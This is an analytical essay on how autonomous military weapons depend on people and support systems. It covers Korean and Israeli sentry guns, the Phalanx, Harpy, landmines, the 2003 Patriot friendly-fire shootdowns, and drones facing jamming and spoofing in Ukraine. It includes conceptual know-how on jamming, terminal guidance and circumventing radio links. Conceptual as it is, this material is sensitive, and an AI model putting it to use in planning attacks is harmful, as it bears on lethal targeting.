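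A North Korean soldier who defects wears an enemy uniform, may carry a rifle and doesn't know the access code. He may be running, because his own side could shoot him. Until he stops and raises his hands, he is very hard to tell from a raider. The robot's ability to recognize surrender could save him, but only if he hears the challenge, understands it and can obey it. A refugee carrying a child, for example, could not raise both hands.

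A farmer who strays into the gun's field of fire is on the army's own side. The army could give the villagers a code, but each would have to remember it when challenged by a machine gun in the dark, and the software would have to understand the answer. The code is better suited to South Korean soldiers, who can practise using it.

Soldiers who surrender in the usual way are the easiest to recognise, and Human Rights Watch has published a photograph of the robot facing one in a test. Wounded soldiers are harder. Gibson thinks robots are nowhere near able to tell whether a wounded man is holding a weapon or lying next to it.

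An operator can use judgement in all these cases, for instance by asking the farmer why he is there. Velez-Green would let the robot fire by itself, as long as an operator can turn it off if it attacks the wrong people. He admits that turning it off might not save the first victims. In a nearly empty zone, most mistakes would involve one person or a small group, so the first victims might be the only ones. He therefore thinks it most important to put such guns only where civilians do not go, but the Korean zone contains a farming village.

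He argues for letting the robot fire without approval because an operator who has to approve every shot could be overwhelmed by attackers arriving in large numbers or in several places, and might react too slowly to a sniper. He thinks that guns without this weakness would help to deter an invasion. But the presumption that everyone is an enemy is most likely to be true during a mass attack. On an ordinary night, there is less hurry and more doubt about who is out there. A commander could therefore keep the guns under human approval and switch them to automatic only during an invasion. Their accuracy would then depend on whether the commander recognised an invasion correctly.

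### The Super aEgis II and the guns around Gaza

Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models of sentry gun when they surveyed the field in 2017. Besides the SGR-A1, they found the South Korean Super aEgis II and the Israeli Sentry Tech, both in use.

The Super aEgis II, which the company DODAAM completed in 2010, usually carries a heavier machine gun and can reportedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. It can also sense explosives under someone's outer clothing. DODAAM designed it to detect people, speak a warning and fire, all by itself. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added modes that put a human in or on the loop. In the most restrictive mode, an operator has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. DODAAM said all its customers had chosen this mode.

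StrategyPage (2011) reported that South Korea was installing the Super aEgis II along the Demilitarised Zone, and that operators controlled whether it could fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that this model, too, never served inside the zone, but that Qatar and the United Arab Emirates used it to protect air bases and other important sites. A sentry gun is harder to use at an air base than on an empty border, because hundreds of people have good reason to be at the base. Treating everyone present as an enemy might work in a strip between two perimeter fences, but not on the runway. DODAAM was reportedly working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. Such software would have trouble identifying a civilian worker, or an attacker in a stolen uniform.

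Israel's army used the Sentry Tech along the fence around the Gaza Strip, in pillboxes hundreds of metres apart. The system alerts an operator, who takes over the gun, can issue a warning and decides whether to fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen found no automatic mode, and Gibson writes that Israel was more emphatic than South Korea about keeping a person in control. Many people live and farm near the Gaza fence, so being there is little indication that someone is a threat, and the operators mostly have to judge that themselves.

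None of the three guns could tell a soldier from a civilian, because they recognised people mainly by heat and movement. Their owners relied on an empty strip of land, an operator or both.

### Missiles, radars and tanks

Some weapons work in surroundings that nobody had to prepare. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun that protects ships from missiles that have got past their other defences. According to Lin and colleagues, it searches, tracks, evaluates threats, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen explain that it selects targets by three questions:

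1. Is the object getting closer?
2. Will it hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path?
3. Is its speed between a lower and an upper limit?

An airliner passing 20 kilometres away fails the second question, and a seagull fails the third. Hardly anything over the open sea except an incoming missile passes all three. Hall quotes the lawyer David Akerson as saying that an incoming rocket "has already established hostility". Walking across a border does not establish hostility in the same way.

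A friendly aircraft that flew straight at the ship at the right speed would also pass the three-question test, and Boulanin and Verbruggen note that close-range guns rarely have equipment for recognising friends. They assume that the guns fire without waiting for approval, but that crews normally supervise them and can stop them. A person also has to switch the system on, and can wait until no friendly aircraft are due.

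The US Army has used a version of the Phalanx on land to protect bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Lin and colleagues report concern that debris from intercepted projectiles could fall on civilians nearby. The land version engages only incoming projectiles, although the naval gun can also fire at fast boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the land version is more restricted because the risk of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders is higher on land.

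The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from around 1990, attacks only radar transmitters because its sensor detects only radar signals. It flies to an area its users chose in advance, searches for a signal and dives into the transmitter. A farmer, a bus or a surrendering soldier emits no radar signal, so the Harpy cannot mistake any of them for its target. This works even over a crowded city, where a camera-guided gun would fail. Korea Peace Now (2020), a peace campaign, writes that South Korea bought 100 Harpys in 1997. If so, the country had owned weapons that attack without approval for about ten years before the argument over its sentry robot.

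The Harpy's narrow sensor also means that the weapon does not detect people standing around the radar, or a school next to it. Users have to find out about these beforehand, and their information goes out of date. A later model, the Harpy NG, can circle for nine hours, during which a family could move into a house that was empty when the weapon took off.

British Brimstone missiles have a mode that limits both where they search and what type of target they attack. Before launch, the operator judges whether there are civilians or friendly forces in an area, then assigns it to the missile as its search area. The missile looks for armoured vehicles there by radar and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Proposals for regulating autonomous weapons often rely on the same two limits. If the operator is right that the area contains only enemy tanks, the missile only has to tell a tank from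 a rock. If there are also buses, it must be able to reject them as targets, though this does not protect the passengers of a bus parked beside a tank.

The operator's judgement and the missile's software can partly replace each other, as the fence and the software can for a sentry gun. Dumouchel observes that people who launch a Brimstone or a Harpy know what kind of target it will have, though not the exact one, whereas people who lay a mine don't know even the kind.

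### The mine behind the fence

Suppose an army buries a pressure mine in a field and builds a fence so high that only enemy soldiers climb it. The mine then kills only enemy soldiers, so it always reaches its goal. It has no operator, so it is more independent of other agents than the SGR-A1 was. It also seems to need no supplies, not even electricity. On all three readings of autonomy, the mine is at least as autonomous as the SGR-A1, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

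If this makes the mine autonomous, any device would be autonomous in a simple enough place, including a mousetrap in a cellar where only mice could set it off.

Some people accept part of this conclusion. Matthew Bolton, a political scientist quoted by Hall, calls landmines "analogue" autonomous weapons and says that an armed robot is in many ways just a high-tech landmine that can fly. Lin and colleagues accept that mines may be autonomous but deny that they are robots, because a simple trigger is not equivalent to a robot's cognitive functions. If it were, they say, a trip wire would be a robot too. This distinction is reasonable, but it does not explain why autonomy matters if a trip wire can have it.

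Dumouchel replies that a mine is automatic, not autonomous, because its response is "invariably triggered". An autonomous system can adjust its response to changing circumstances.

This doesn't quite exclude the mine. A mine that explodes only if the weight on it lies between two set values responds differently to a fox, a soldier and a tank. Requiring that the device sometimes respond differently to the same stimulus, as an agent with Castelfranchi's autonomy from stimuli does, wouldn't solve the problem either. An engineer could fit the mine with a counter, so that it ignores the first two soldiers and explodes under the third, but this would hardly make it more autonomous in any interesting way.

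A better version requires the adjustments to help the device reach its goal when circumstances change. When a missile swerves, the Phalanx corrects its aim. When a Harpy cannot find its preferred radar, it looks for a secondary target. When an intruder raises his hands, the SGR-A1 is supposed to recognise the gesture. But if someone cuts a hole in the fence and a farmer walks in, the mine explodes under him as it would under a soldier. The mine's counter doesn't help, because it is unrelated to who is standing on the mine.

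This version excludes the mine, but only because of what the mine would do in other circumstances. Behind an intact fence, nothing happens that would require an adjustment, so the mine and the cleverest robot get the same results. Success in a single prepared place is therefore not enough for autonomy in this sense. This supports the defenders of intrinsic abilities, since a robot would keep part of what makes it autonomous if it moved to another place. Antsaklis's definition leads to a similar conclusion. The fenced mine is autonomous with respect to its goal, but under a set of uncertainties so small that its level of autonomy would be close to zero.

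The reply must also specify which function the device can adjust. The Phalanx adjusts its aim many times a second but chooses its targets by three fixed criteria. Dumouchel mentions the PMK-2 sea mine, which fires a torpedo at a passing ship, so it too can direct its attack at a moving target. But he likens it to ordinary landmines in one respect, because the people who lay it don't know which ship it will hit. The ability to adjust how it attacks doesn't make a weapon better at choosing whom to attack, which is what most people worry about.

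Dumouchel's distinction explains well why few people would call the fenced mine autonomous, but it is a poor way to judge how dangerous a weapon is. As long as the fence stands, the mine kills fewer unintended victims than an adaptable gun above a busy street.

In Hall's article, Akerson says one advantage of replacing mines with robots is that an army can remove a robot completely. Mines often stay in the ground long after the soldiers have left, while the fence rusts and the warning signs fall over. Somebody has to maintain the fence for as long as the mine can still explode, so a fenced mine does need supplies.

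## Supporting systems and the boundary of the robot

A military drone needs far more attention than a fenced mine, and much of it comes from people thousands of kilometres away. Dumouchel argues that a drone is autonomous only as part of a larger system, which may include reconnaissance aircraft, radar, satellite navigation, radio contact with soldiers on the ground and a base that partly controls the drone. People also have to repair and arm the drone, set its objectives and supply it with data.

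### The absent warriors

Dumouchel calls many of these people "absent warrior combatants". They are absent from the site of the violence but take a direct part in it, which in his view separates them from people who only handle logistics. He includes computer analysts, radar operators on ships, and the crews in Nevada who have flown American drones over Yemen and Afghanistan. In each crew, the pilot pulls the trigger while a sensor operator in the next seat keeps a laser on the target until the missile hits. Some drone pilots have been civilians working for private contractors.

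It is hard to say exactly who counts as an absent warrior. The sensor operator clearly does and the cook at the Nevada base clearly doesn't, but the mechanic who loads the missile and an analyst who marked a house as a weapons store a month ago are less clear cases. One possible test is whether a person's work helps determine what the weapon hits, which would include the analyst but not the mechanic.

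Dumouchel also claims that each operation involves more people as weapons become more autonomous. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) give him some support in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, where they call it a myth that automation reduces the need for staff, because operators take on the extra work of monitoring the machine. But Dumouchel gives no head counts, and his main example, the drones flown from Nevada, does not fit the claim. Those drones need pilots and sensor operators because they do not aim and fire by themselves. A Harpy, which finds its target radar transmitter by itself, needs neither after launch.

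His evidence better supports the claim that an army fighting from far away needs people and equipment to replace the eyes and judgement of a soldier on the spot. Making the weapon more autonomous might increase or reduce this need, depending on the weapon.

### One mission from planning to landing

Suppose an air force sends an armed drone to spend most of a day watching a road 1,000 kilometres from its airfield, and to attack a particular vehicle if it appears. The drone flies itself along a route, and a distant crew controls its camera and missiles.

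Work on a drone attack starts long before takeoff. Schraagen writes in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024) that hundreds of people can spend months choosing targets, and that these people, rather than the crew at the controls, designate what the drone will attack.

| Stage | What the drone needs | Who supplies it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | A target, a route and rules for attacking | Intelligence staff, planners, lawyers, a commander | The mission does not start, or the drone follows the wrong vehicle |
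| Preparation | Repairs, fuel, missiles, maps, radio codes | Mechanics, technicians, contractors | The drone stays on the ground, or takes off with a fault or an old map |
| Takeoff | A runway, a weather report, a short-range radio link | Airfield staff and a local crew | The drone waits |
| Flight to the road | Position signals and clear airspace | Satellite operators, air traffic controllers | Its estimate of its position drifts, or it strays into the path of other aircraft |
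| Watching the road | A satellite link and people to interpret the video | Satellite operators, the distant crew, analysts | The drone circles or flies home by a stored route |
| Attack | Approval and a laser on the target | A commander, the pilot, the sensor operator | The drone does not fire |
| Landing | A short-range link and a free runway | The local crew and airfield staff | The drone diverts, or runs out of fuel and crashes |

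Some drones can take off and land automatically, which removes the need for a local pilot but not for a runway.

The drone carries what people supply during planning and preparation, such as fuel and target information, so an enemy cannot remove it by cutting every radio link in mid-flight. But fuel runs down and information goes out of date. For example, the drone cannot detect that somebody has since sold the vehicle it is looking for. The signals, video analysis and approvals that people supply during the flight are more up to date, but an enemy can interrupt them, for instance by jamming.

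Engineers can often replace one kind of support with the other. If technicians load detailed pictures of the ground onto the drone before takeoff, it can work out its position without satellites by comparing them with its camera images. The drone then looks more self-reliant in the air, although preparing it may have taken more people. The method fails over ground that has changed since the pictures were taken, such as a town after heavy shelling.

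Approval differs from everything else in the table because a drone could be built to fire without it, whereas no drone can fly without fuel. Dumouchel stresses that armed drones wait for a human command because people have decided that they should. Designers therefore also have to decide what the drone does when a request for approval gets no answer. If it holds its fire, an enemy can disarm it by cutting the communication link, but if it is allowed to fire, cutting the link turns it into an autonomous weapon.

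### Where the robot ends

If we counted the crew, the ground station and the satellites as parts of the robot, it would depend much less on anything outside it.

According to Antsaklis, a car and its driver together form a highly autonomous system because they can keep to a lane at a steady speed despite gusts of wind and hills. The car alone is less autonomous because it may need help. He explains that control engineers imagine a boundary around a system, and what they put inside it depends on the system's goals.

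This is a problem for his definition, which requires the system to succeed without external intervention. Once the driver is inside the boundary, her steering is no longer external. By the same reasoning, a toy car and the child holding its remote control together count as an autonomous system. Krakauer and colleagues had a similar problem with their measures of autonomy, which never fall when the boundary widens. So we need a reason to choose one boundary over another.

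A lawyer might draw the robot's boundary by ownership. The United States owns the GPS satellites, so they would be part of an American drone but not of an identical Danish one. The American drone would then be more autonomous, which makes no sense to an engineer but would to a Danish defence minister, who has to consider whether a foreign government could switch off her drones.

Physical connection is an easier test to apply. The parts bolted to the sentry gun count as part of the robot because they move with it from the border to the street, while the fence stays behind. But some weapons come in several pieces. The American Patriot air-defence system has its radar, control station and missile launchers on separate vehicles, and nobody would judge a launcher by itself as an air-defence weapon.

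One could instead draw the boundary by control. The launchers would then belong with the control station because the station directs them, and the satellite would stay outside because the drone cannot direct it. This test works well for equipment but badly for people. If the crew belongs to the drone because it controls the drone, then the commander who can order the crew to turn back seems to belong too, as does the minister who can dismiss the commander.

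The best boundary seems to depend on why someone is asking, as with the patrol robot and its beacons. A buyer comparing two drones can put the crews inside or outside the boundary, as long as she treats both drones alike. An enemy looking for a weak point should include the satellites and the ground station. After an attack on the wrong house, investigators need to include the people who chose the target, because examining only the aircraft would not reveal an error in the target list.

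People can mislead themselves or others by changing what they count as part of the robot partway through an argument. A salesman might count the distant crew as part of the drone when he says it can tell a soldier from a farmer, and leave the crew out when he says it needs no pilot. The first claim could be true of the drone and crew together, and the second of the drone alone.

Careful wording avoids some of these problems. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a volume of essays for NATO, Williams recommends replacing "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions". An engineer can then describe the drone's steering as automatic without deciding whether the crew is part of the drone, but she still has to say what the steering relies on.

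### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode, the Patriot is an autonomous weapon system with a human on the loop.

Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, once asked an engineer where the automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots operate much lower, where many more objects are hard to identify.

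During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, according to a Defense Science Board task force (2005).

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The RAF gives the local time as 2.48 a.m. on 23 March and names the two dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

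The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the British inquiry. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a radar screen symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent a radio challenge, which the identification equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

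The inquiry board named eight contributory factors. Several concerned support that was missing that night:

- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and did not have the full picture of the airspace. The board thought that a fuller picture would probably have helped the crew to identify the Tornado as friendly.
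- Nobody had loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that the coalition was using. The board believed that the poor connection with headquarters might have made these codes harder to obtain.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit instruments did not alert the crew.

If the power failure stopped the Tornado's equipment from transmitting at all, the missing codes would have made no difference, though the board still counted them as a factor.

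Other factors arose much earlier. The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path, using very broad criteria based on missiles from all over the world. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system.

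*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation also concluded that the crew had followed the existing rules. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns, whereas in the British account the crew decided to fire. On either account, nobody corrected the computer's mistake.

One of the board's eight factors was "Autonomous Patriot battery operation", meaning that the battery was working largely cut off from its headquarters. The battery was unusually independent of other agents that night, which made it worse at telling friends from enemies. Losing support can therefore make a system more autonomous in the sense of being independent of other agents, but less autonomous in the sense of being able to do its task well by itself.

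The second shootdown shows that restoring the links is not always enough. On 2 April 2003, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official American findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. A second battery then made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading towards it. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

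Contact between the batteries and the command centre only spread the error. Suppose a battery mistakes a jet for a missile once in 1,000 flights. If two batteries make their mistakes independently, both will be wrong about the same jet once in a million flights. But if the same thing misleads both, such as a flaw in their shared software, the second report adds almost no evidence that the jet is a missile.

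Hawley gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby, so a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

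The two accounts disagree about what the operators saw, but perhaps not about the order. If readying the launchers was bound to make them fire, the official summary could fairly call the order to ready them an order to launch. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Central Command, which ran the war, told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board task force thought the Patriots' largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, which was not what they faced. In 30 days they engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The Patriots shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, but two of the 11 targets they engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly. As with the gun above the street, a small error rate produced a large share of wrong targets, because friendly flights far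 outnumbered enemy missiles.

The task force also found that air-defence systems on the ground, at sea and in the air could not reliably share and match what they detected, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The encrypted identification system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The task force recommended repairing it, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control.

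More control would help only if the operators had the skill to use it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Training is also a kind of support, and it has to be provided well before a launch.

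### Autonomy without a single owner

Several researchers have concluded from cases like these that autonomy is not a property of the machine alone. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues describe autonomy as an interaction between a machine, its work and its situation, rather than a "widget", or component, that engineers can add.

They also distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. People trust a machine too much when they let it act freely in situations it cannot handle, and underuse it when they keep it from work it could do. NASA, for example, had a large team of engineers direct its early Mars rovers in detail because a mistake would have been expensive. The Patriots in automatic mode are a clear case of too much trust.

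"Self-sufficiency" is a slightly misleading word for what they lacked, however, because Bradshaw and colleagues use it to cover both managing without supplies and being good enough at the task. The battery that shot down the Tornado had enough electricity and missiles but lacked information and suitable criteria.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman takes a similar view. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, she wrote that autonomy is best understood as a capacity that particular arrangements of people and technologies make possible, rather than something an individual person or machine has. The Tornado case partly supports her view. The same crew might have held its fire if it had had a direct link to headquarters, a different route home or narrower criteria in the computer.

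But the parts still have abilities and faults of their own, and an account that describes only the whole system makes it harder to identify what to fix. The senior officer who reviewed the British inquiry recommended changing the Tornado so that a cockpit warning would appear whenever its identification equipment failed. This change to the aircraft alone would be useful near any air-defence battery.

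Herbert Simon held that people's rationality is "bounded" because they can reason only about a simplified model of the world. Schraagen applies this idea to machines, whose autonomy he thinks is bounded in the same way. He distinguishes "platform autonomy", a weapon's capacity to select and engage targets, from "mission autonomy", which concerns what the weapon should do and within what limits. The term "mission autonomy" is confusing, because Schraagen assigns these decisions to people. But he is right that someone who looks only at what happens after a weapon is activated misses most of the decisions that led to an attack.

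From this he infers that even loitering weapons such as the Harpy are under human control, since people program the types of target they attack. This goes too far. By the same reasoning, a landmine is under human control because people choose how much weight will set it off. Setting limits in advance gives people control only as far as they foresee the conditions in which the weapon will operate. People chose the Patriot's broad criteria for recognising missiles long before anyone knew that a Tornado would descend towards Kuwait that night.

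### Soldiers need supplies too

If a drone is not autonomous by itself because it needs so much support, the same should be true of soldiers, who need food, ammunition, transport, doctors, intelligence reports and orders. Yet Dumouchel calls soldiers fully autonomous lethal weapon systems. Bradshaw and colleagues discuss a member of the US Navy SEALs, an elite force most people consider highly autonomous. He relies on his team for things no individual could do, and the team relies on the rest of the navy.

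Soldiers often depend on at least as much as robots do. A soldier needs water every day, while a sentry gun can stand in a desert for months with only a cable. The fenced mine needs even less, but nobody thinks it is more autonomous than the soldier.

Soldiers cope better than most machines when support fails. A soldier whose radio breaks can borrow another, send someone with a message or work out what her commander would want. A drone that loses its link follows the procedure its makers gave it for that situation. Suchman traces the difference to the way people follow rules. Military orders always leave gaps, which soldiers fill by judging the situation, whereas designers have to specify exactly when a machine should act. This contrast was sharper in 2016, before computer programs could follow loosely worded instructions. The difference is in how many situations each can handle, and engineers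 can reduce it.

A soldier can also question or refuse the aims that others give her. Schraagen discusses the researcher Kaber's definition of autonomy, which requires an agent to be viable in its surroundings, function without help from other agents and govern itself, including the freedom to define its goals. Kaber observes that people are not viable everywhere either, for example outside the Earth's atmosphere. But he thinks that present machines lack self-governance altogether.

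One can test whether supplies or aims make the difference by varying them separately. A soldier under siege who eats only what aircraft drop and receives new orders every hour depends heavily on other people, but she can still refuse to shoot a prisoner. A robot that runs on sunlight, repairs itself and needs no signals would need far less support, but it might be unable to do anything except carry out its last order. Most people would still say that the soldier is autonomous in a way that such a robot is not, so the difference cannot lie in the amount of support.

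The soldier's autonomy is closer to Kant's sense of the word than to the engineer's. In the engineer's sense, the solar-powered robot may well be more autonomous than the soldier. The objection therefore refutes the view that only machines need support. But it does not show that drones and soldiers are alike, because a drone's aims come from other people in a way that a soldier's do not.

Soldiers have some say over their aims because they can refuse orders, although they do not choose their wars and an army may imprison those who disobey. An army that punishes a soldier for refusing assumes that the choice was hers. A soldier who will not fire at a school may keep refusing after her commander repeats the order. Engineers can also build a drone that rejects any target near a school, but the drone is applying a rule they gave it, and its owners can delete that rule.

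But her power to refuse does little good if she does not know what she is being asked to do. Everyone in the Patriot crew would presumably have refused to fire if they had known the target was a British aircraft. They fired because the screen showed it as a missile, they had a minute to decide, and they had no direct link to anyone with a fuller picture of the airspace.

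## Combat robots in contested environments

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was isolated by missing equipment and codes, not by the enemy. In a contested environment, an opponent deliberately tries to isolate machines and changes the conditions they work in, for example by setting out inflatable tanks as decoys. Rain and hills can also defeat a robot, but unlike an opponent, they don't become harder to deal with once engineers find a way to cope with them.

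### Why results from a test range do not carry over

The success rate from a test range is usually an average over conditions that the testers chose:

R = Σ p(c) × s(c)

Here c is a condition, p(c) is the share of test runs held under it, and s(c) is the machine's success rate under it. Suppose a drone recognises a tank 95 per cent of the time on open ground, 80 per cent among trees and 30 per cent among decoys. If testers hold 60 per cent of their runs on open ground, 30 per cent among trees and 10 per cent among decoys, R is 84 per cent.

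In war, the opponent influences p(c). An enemy who finds out about the decoys will put them everywhere, and the drone's success rate will fall towards 30 per cent even though the drone has not changed. More runs on the same range would make the 84 per cent figure more precise but not a better forecast. Buyers learn more from the three separate rates, especially the lowest.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the main study of Ukrainian practice, draws on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers up to early 2025. It describes target-recognition software as good in controlled settings but less precise in real combat, where there are decoys, camouflage, fog and densely built towns.

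The X2, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Skydio, met US military requirements from the early 2010s. American forces fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan at that time faced little or no jamming, so the drone used fixed radio frequencies. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jammers cut its communications and shortened its range. Skydio says it had warned that this would happen. Its staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine while developing a successor.

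Testers can also use the opponent's methods on the range. In 2024 another American company, Shield AI, flew its V-BAT drone in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a battery of anti-aircraft missiles for a rocket strike. These flights are much better evidence than an unopposed test flight, but they show only how the drone performed against the jammers of 2024, with the company's engineers there to help.

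### How jamming cuts the links

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot steers by live video from its camera. Most carry explosives and crash into their target. The pilot sends commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the commands.

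In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the ratio of signal to noise at the drone is proportional to

(distance to jammer / distance to pilot)²

Suppose a pilot flies a drone at a tank 10 kilometres away that has a jammer on its roof. As the drone goes from 1,000 metres to 250 metres from the tank, the jammer's noise becomes 16 times stronger at the drone, while the pilot's signal becomes about 15 per cent weaker. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of roughly 19 in the final approach, when the pilot most needs to steer. The drone is also descending, so hills and buildings start to block the signal.

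CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones with generators to cover wide areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones. Many FPV drones need constant manual control, so they often crash when they lose their link.

Satellite navigation is even easier to jam, because the signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away and are very faint by the time they arrive. A receiver calculates its position by comparing signals from several satellites, so an opponent can also send false signals to make it calculate the wrong position, which is known as spoofing. A drone's software can easily detect that a signal has disappeared, but a convincing false signal may lead the drone to the wrong place without any warning.

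### What each remedy removes and adds

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack without its pilot. CSIS describes how this works in VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area while the screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. If jamming begins, a cruise-control mode keeps the drone's height, speed and direction steady until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds and marks a target in the video, and the drone steers itself into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

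A similar module from the company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the marked object in the camera image, and another flies the drone. Tracking is easier than choosing a target because the software only has to follow the same object.

CSIS reports that the distance at which the drone can lock on has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat. At 300 metres, a drone approaching a protected tank is almost inside the jammer's range before the pilot can mark anything. At 1 kilometre, the pilot can mark the tank while the link is still good. But nobody may be able to call the drone off during the rest of the flight, which at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds from 1 kilometre, compared with 11 seconds from 300 metres. The maker of another system, ZIR, says that it works on its own for up to 3 kilometres, which would take nearly two minutes at that speed.

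Visual navigation, which compares camera images with stored pictures of the ground, lets Ukrainian long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints without satellite signals. Planners lay out these routes to avoid Russian air defences. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, told CSIS that he gets a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission, written by people he does not know. Visual navigation also requires landmarks that the camera can see. Skydio's version, which tracks the drone's movement with six cameras, at first worked only below 30 metres because too few features were visible higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres.

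A thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. Relays, often drones themselves, pass radio signals over hills and buildings.

| Remedy | Dependence it removes | Dependence it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | The radio link during the final approach | An onboard computer, a clear view of the target, and a correct choice before the link fails |
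| Visual navigation | Satellite signals | Recent pictures, visible landmarks and people to plan the route |
| Fibre-optic cable | The radio link during the whole flight | A spool of cable, and a route on which it will neither snag nor run out |
| Relay | A direct line from pilot to drone | Another aircraft or mast, with its own power, crew and radio links |

Only terminal guidance and visual navigation make the drone more independent of other agents. A drone on a fibre-optic cable depends on its pilot as much as ever, but has a more reliable link. According to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

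A weapon can also cope better with jamming because a support system has improved, without becoming more autonomous. Russia's guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) cites researchers who attribute this to improved satellite navigation.

An army can also lose a support system without any enemy action, and robots that depend on it can fail even though they are undamaged. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, a military satellite service from the American company SpaceX, disrupted communications for Ukrainian helicopter crews and interceptor drones hunting Russian attack drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, passed on a report that every mission using the service had failed after three days of restrictions. A few weeks earlier, Euronews had warned in *Ukraine improves drone interception rates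 despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) that problems with Starlink, SpaceX's civilian network, threatened Ukraine's progress in shooting down jet-powered drones.

### Who chooses the target in Ukraine

Guided drones were rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it ordered that year. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance spread widely among FPV drones in 2025. In 2026 it spread to larger fixed-wing drones, which since the spring have been striking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

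Ukrainian forces automate steering in the last stage of an attack more often than any other function. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, puts this stage at the last several hundred metres. Software also finds and labels possible targets in the video and, on some long-range drones, navigates without satellites. According to CSIS, the Lyutyi drone flies parts of its route alone, but a person usually steers it during the final approach, more than 1,000 kilometres from its base.

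A person normally chooses the target. CSIS found that Ukrainian officers wanted to automate as much as possible except the decision to attack, and that no system on the battlefield yet met CSIS's strict definition of autonomy. Russian practice in mid-2025 seems to have been similar. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian drone, the Tyuvik, that strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target. Under the American definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous, like a homing missile, even if nobody can stop it after it loses its link to the operator.

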